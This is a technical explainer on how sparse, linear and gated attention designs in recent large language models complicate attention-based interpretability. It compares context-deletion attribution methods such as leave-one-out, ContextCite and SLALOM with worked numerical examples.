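DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one, or nearly to zero. The head can then pass on almost nothing without using a token in the text as an attention sink. Anyone comparing these weights with those of an ordinary model should report how far their sum falls below one instead of rescaling them to sum to one.

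### DeepSeek's indexer, step by step

In *sparse attention*, each position reads only part of the text. DeepSeek-V3.2 chooses that part with a small additional component, the *indexer*, which has its own queries and keys. At position $t$, the indexer works as follows.

1. It compares each of its queries with the indexer key of every earlier token $s$ and replaces negative results with zero.
2. It adds up the results, using weights $w_{t,j}$ that depend on the token at position $t$:

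$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\max\!\big(0,\; q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s\big)$$

3. It keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. The layer's ordinary heads compute their attention weights over those tokens only.

For example, suppose two indexer queries have weights 1 and 0.5. Their match values are 3 and −2 for "Anna", 1 and 2 for "Ben", and −1 and 0 for "the". Negative matches count as zero, so the tokens score 3, 2 and 0. If the layer could keep only two tokens, it would keep "Anna" and "Ben", and the heads would divide their attention between them.

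DeepSeek trained the indexer to match the heads' combined attention. For each query, it added up the attention weights from all heads, rescaled them to sum to one, and used the result as the target distribution for the indexer's scores. For the first 1,000 steps, the heads attended to the whole text and DeepSeek trained only the indexer. For the next 15,000 steps, the heads attended only to the selected tokens, and DeepSeek trained the rest of the model as well. The indexer was still trained only to match the heads' attention, and the rest of the model only to predict text.

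The indexer comes close to being the separate gate that *The Giant Hippocampus* found missing from ordinary self-attention. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) describes the list of selected tokens as the only link between the indexer and the rest of the layer. An experimenter can therefore add tokens to the list or remove them without changing any key or value that the heads use. If a model misses a fact whose tokens the indexer left out, adding them back would test whether the omission caused the miss.

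The indexer's scores are an imperfect measure of how much each token matters. DeepSeek trained the indexer to match attention weights, so an attention sink with a tiny value vector can score as highly as a token that contributes a great deal. In the longer training stage, DeepSeek compared the indexer with the attention heads only on the tokens the indexer had selected, so training did not directly correct it for leaving out a useful token.

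Rounding can change which tokens near the cut-off are selected, and some systems approximate the search to speed it up. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures such approximations by *recall*, the proportion of the full indexer's choices that they recover. Researchers should log the list of selected tokens that the service used, since a recomputed list may differ.

### Whether a token that the selector leaves out is ignored

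A token outside the selected 2,048 has an attention weight of exactly zero at that position and layer. But other tokens can relay its content, as they can in a model without a selector. If "Anna has the key" is near the start of the text, the full stop after it has fewer than 2,048 tokens before it and can attend to all of them. The answer can then depend on "Anna" even if the final position selects only the full stop from that sentence.

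By the definition used here, a token left out of one list is not necessarily ignored. For a stricter test, a researcher can collect the lists from every layer and position and look for any chain of reads that leads from the token to the answer. Without such a chain, the token's content cannot have reached the answer. There will nearly always be a chain, though, because later tokens read their close neighbours, and only an intervention can show whether it carried anything important.

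DeepSeek's own comparison is consistent with this. The version with sparse attention performed about as well as its predecessor on tasks with short and long texts, and scored four points higher on one independent long-text test. The model therefore seems not to need direct access to the tokens it leaves out. But DeepSeek retrained the whole model with the selector in place, so the model may have learned to copy more information into tokens that the selector tends to keep.

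Exclusions in different layers are not independent evidence. *Multi-layer Indexer* points out that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets, and some models deliberately reuse one selection across layers. In GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four layers share one selection, so a mistake in it is counted four times.

At each step in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the first layer in the upper half to run a full search also selects a pool of candidate positions (16,384 in DeepSeek's example). Later layers select their 512 entries only from this pool, so they cannot access anything outside it at that step except recent tokens, which every layer reads through its window.

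This model also restores some of the division of labour that Lindsay described in older translation systems. All the long-range keys and values in its upper 20 layers come from the output of the lower 20. An upper layer's selections can change later queries but not the stored encoding of distant text. For those layers, a researcher can therefore hold that encoding fixed by leaving the lower 20 unchanged.

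### Layers without attention weights

*Linear* or *recurrent* attention layers keep no separate keys and values for earlier tokens. They store a table of fixed size and update it with each token. Rizwan and colleagues use this simplified form:

$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = \big(S_t^\top q_t\big) \odot g_t$$

The decay $a_t$ has components between 0 and 1 that shrink the old contents of the table, and $g_t$ is a gate on the output. No attention weight appears anywhere, but we can recover something like one by tracing each token's share of the table:

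$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \omega_{ts}\,\big(v_s \odot g_t\big), \qquad \omega_{ts} = q_t^\top\, \mathrm{Diag}(a_{s+1} \odot \cdots \odot a_t)\, k_s$$

The implied weight $\omega_{ts}$ combines the match between query and key with all the decay since token $s$. It can be negative, and the weights need not sum to one. With a constant decay of 0.99 per token, a token keeps only about 0.00004 of its original strength after 1,000 more tokens. This loss happens before the question arrives, so it is part of encoding. The query can still give more weight to some of what remains.

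Layers in production models usually also overwrite old contents that resemble the new key. The implied weights then take longer to calculate, because each later token changes what earlier tokens stored.

Measures designed for softmax attention skip layers that don't use it. Rizwan and colleagues' measure of average attention to the first token includes only softmax layers, which make up 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. If this measure showed that attention sinks had almost disappeared from such a model, the result would not cover most of the model's layers.

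### Leading open designs in late 2026

Raschka's gallery shows how far these designs have spread among large models.

| Model | Date | Layers | Where tokens have their own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy4 | November 2026 | 78 sparse | Every layer, for up to 2,048 selected tokens |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | November 2026 | 37 with heavily merged entries, 6 sparse | The 6 sparse layers, for selected tokens |
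| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 linear, 24 sparse | The 24 sparse layers, for up to 2,048 selected tokens |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model | October 2026 | 46 sliding-window, 16 global | All tokens in 16 layers, recent ones in 46 |

In three of these four models, no layer gives every token in a long text its own attention weight. Several also have gated heads. GLM-5.4, which Raschka dates to 23 November, runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so a researcher has to say which pass an attention weight from those layers comes from.

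A heat map of Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore show at most a quarter of its attention layers. Contributions are easier to compare across designs, because every layer in these designs still adds up terms that come from particular tokens. Influence on the answer means the same thing in all of the designs.

### Deleting parts of the context

Influence is also the only one of the three that a customer can measure in a closed model, by deleting parts of the prompt. First divide the context into sources, such as sentences. Let $v_j$ be 1 if source $j$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $p(v)$ be the probability of the model's original answer given what remains. Attribution methods usually work with the log-odds:

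$$f(v) = \log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}$$

The *leave-one-out* score of source $j$ is the drop in $f$ when only that source is missing:

$$\tau_j = f(1,\dots,1) - f(1,\dots,\underbrace{0}_{j},\dots,1)$$

This takes one run for every source. *ContextCite* (2024) needs fewer. It deletes random subsets of the sources, records $f$ each time, and fits a linear approximation:

$$\hat f(v) = b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

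The weight $w_j$ is the attribution score. The fit favours solutions with mostly zero weights, because a few sources often explain a statement well. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores. One method scores larger groups of sentences first, then examines only the promising groups. Another uses a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins produced scores that were less similar to the target model's.

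Methods that require the probability of a text supplied by the customer may not work on closed systems, because the interface may return probabilities only for text it has just generated, or none at all. For a one-word answer, the customer can estimate the probability by asking many times and counting how often that answer appears. A long answer will hardly ever recur word for word, so a proxy may be the only option.

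### Two sources that repeat each other

Suppose sources A and B both say that Anna has the key. The model answers "Anna" with log-odds of 3 (a probability of 95%) if it is given at least one of them, and −3 (5%) if it is given neither. In a contrasting case, the answer requires combining the two sources. The linear weights in the table come from an ordinary least-squares fit to all four combinations of A and B being present or absent.

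| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Linear weight, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B repeat each other | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The answer needs both | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

When two sources repeat each other, leave-one-out makes each look unimportant, although deleting both changes the log-odds by 6. The linear fit gives each a reasonable weight of 3, but it gives the same weights when the answer depends on having both sources. Those weights alone therefore can't show whether the answer would survive the loss of one source. Running both methods would distinguish the two cases.

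Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, handle the repeated sources differently again. Their method starts with the text just before the predicted token and extends it backwards, one token at a time. Each added token is scored by how much closer it brings the prediction to the one made from the full context. If A comes before B, B is added first and gets all the credit. Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score means a token matters given the text that follows it, not in isolation.

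No linear approximation can fit the example exactly, because the values for "neither" and "both" would need to have the same sum as the values for "A only" and "B only", but the first sum is 0 and the second is 6. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that the structure of transformers prevents them from representing linear or additive models of this kind. A single head gives an idea of why. If we add an identical copy of the token to a one-token text, an additive model doubles the token's effect, while a softmax average stays the same.

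*ContextCite* can still be useful, because its linear fits were often quite faithful, and an approximation can predict well without being exact. Users can test a fit on deletions that were not used to produce it.

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative, SLALOM, which gives each token a value $v_i$ and a strength $s_i$ and takes a softmax average:

$$F = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

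This average handles repetition well when applied to whole sources. If the rest of the prompt has a value of −3 and a strength of 0, and A and B each have a value of 3 and a strength of 5, then $F$ is −3 with neither source, 2.96 with one and 2.98 with both. The average cannot reproduce the case in which the answer needs both sources. If $F$ stays at −3 with either source alone, each source must have a value of −3, so the average with both is also −3.

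### Why deletion cannot separate encoding from selection

Deleting a source removes all its effects, including those on how the model encoded later text and where heads attended. In this invented example, a single head has to pass on a target whose transformed value is 2, and a distractor comes before the target.

| | Target's weight | Target's value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the distractor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
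| Distractor takes half the attention and has a value of 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Distractor takes no attention but has corrupted the target's encoding | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting the distractor raises the output from 1 to 2 in both cases, so leave-one-out gives it the same score, even though the first case is a selection fault and the second is an encoding fault.

If the two mechanisms respond identically to every subset of sources, more deletions cannot distinguish them. All the methods above calculate their scores only from those responses, so they give both mechanisms the same scores. This is true even of SLALOM, whose strengths and values look like attention weights and value vectors. Kim and Kim's method for recovering the real quantities from outputs does not help here because it covers only a single attention layer.
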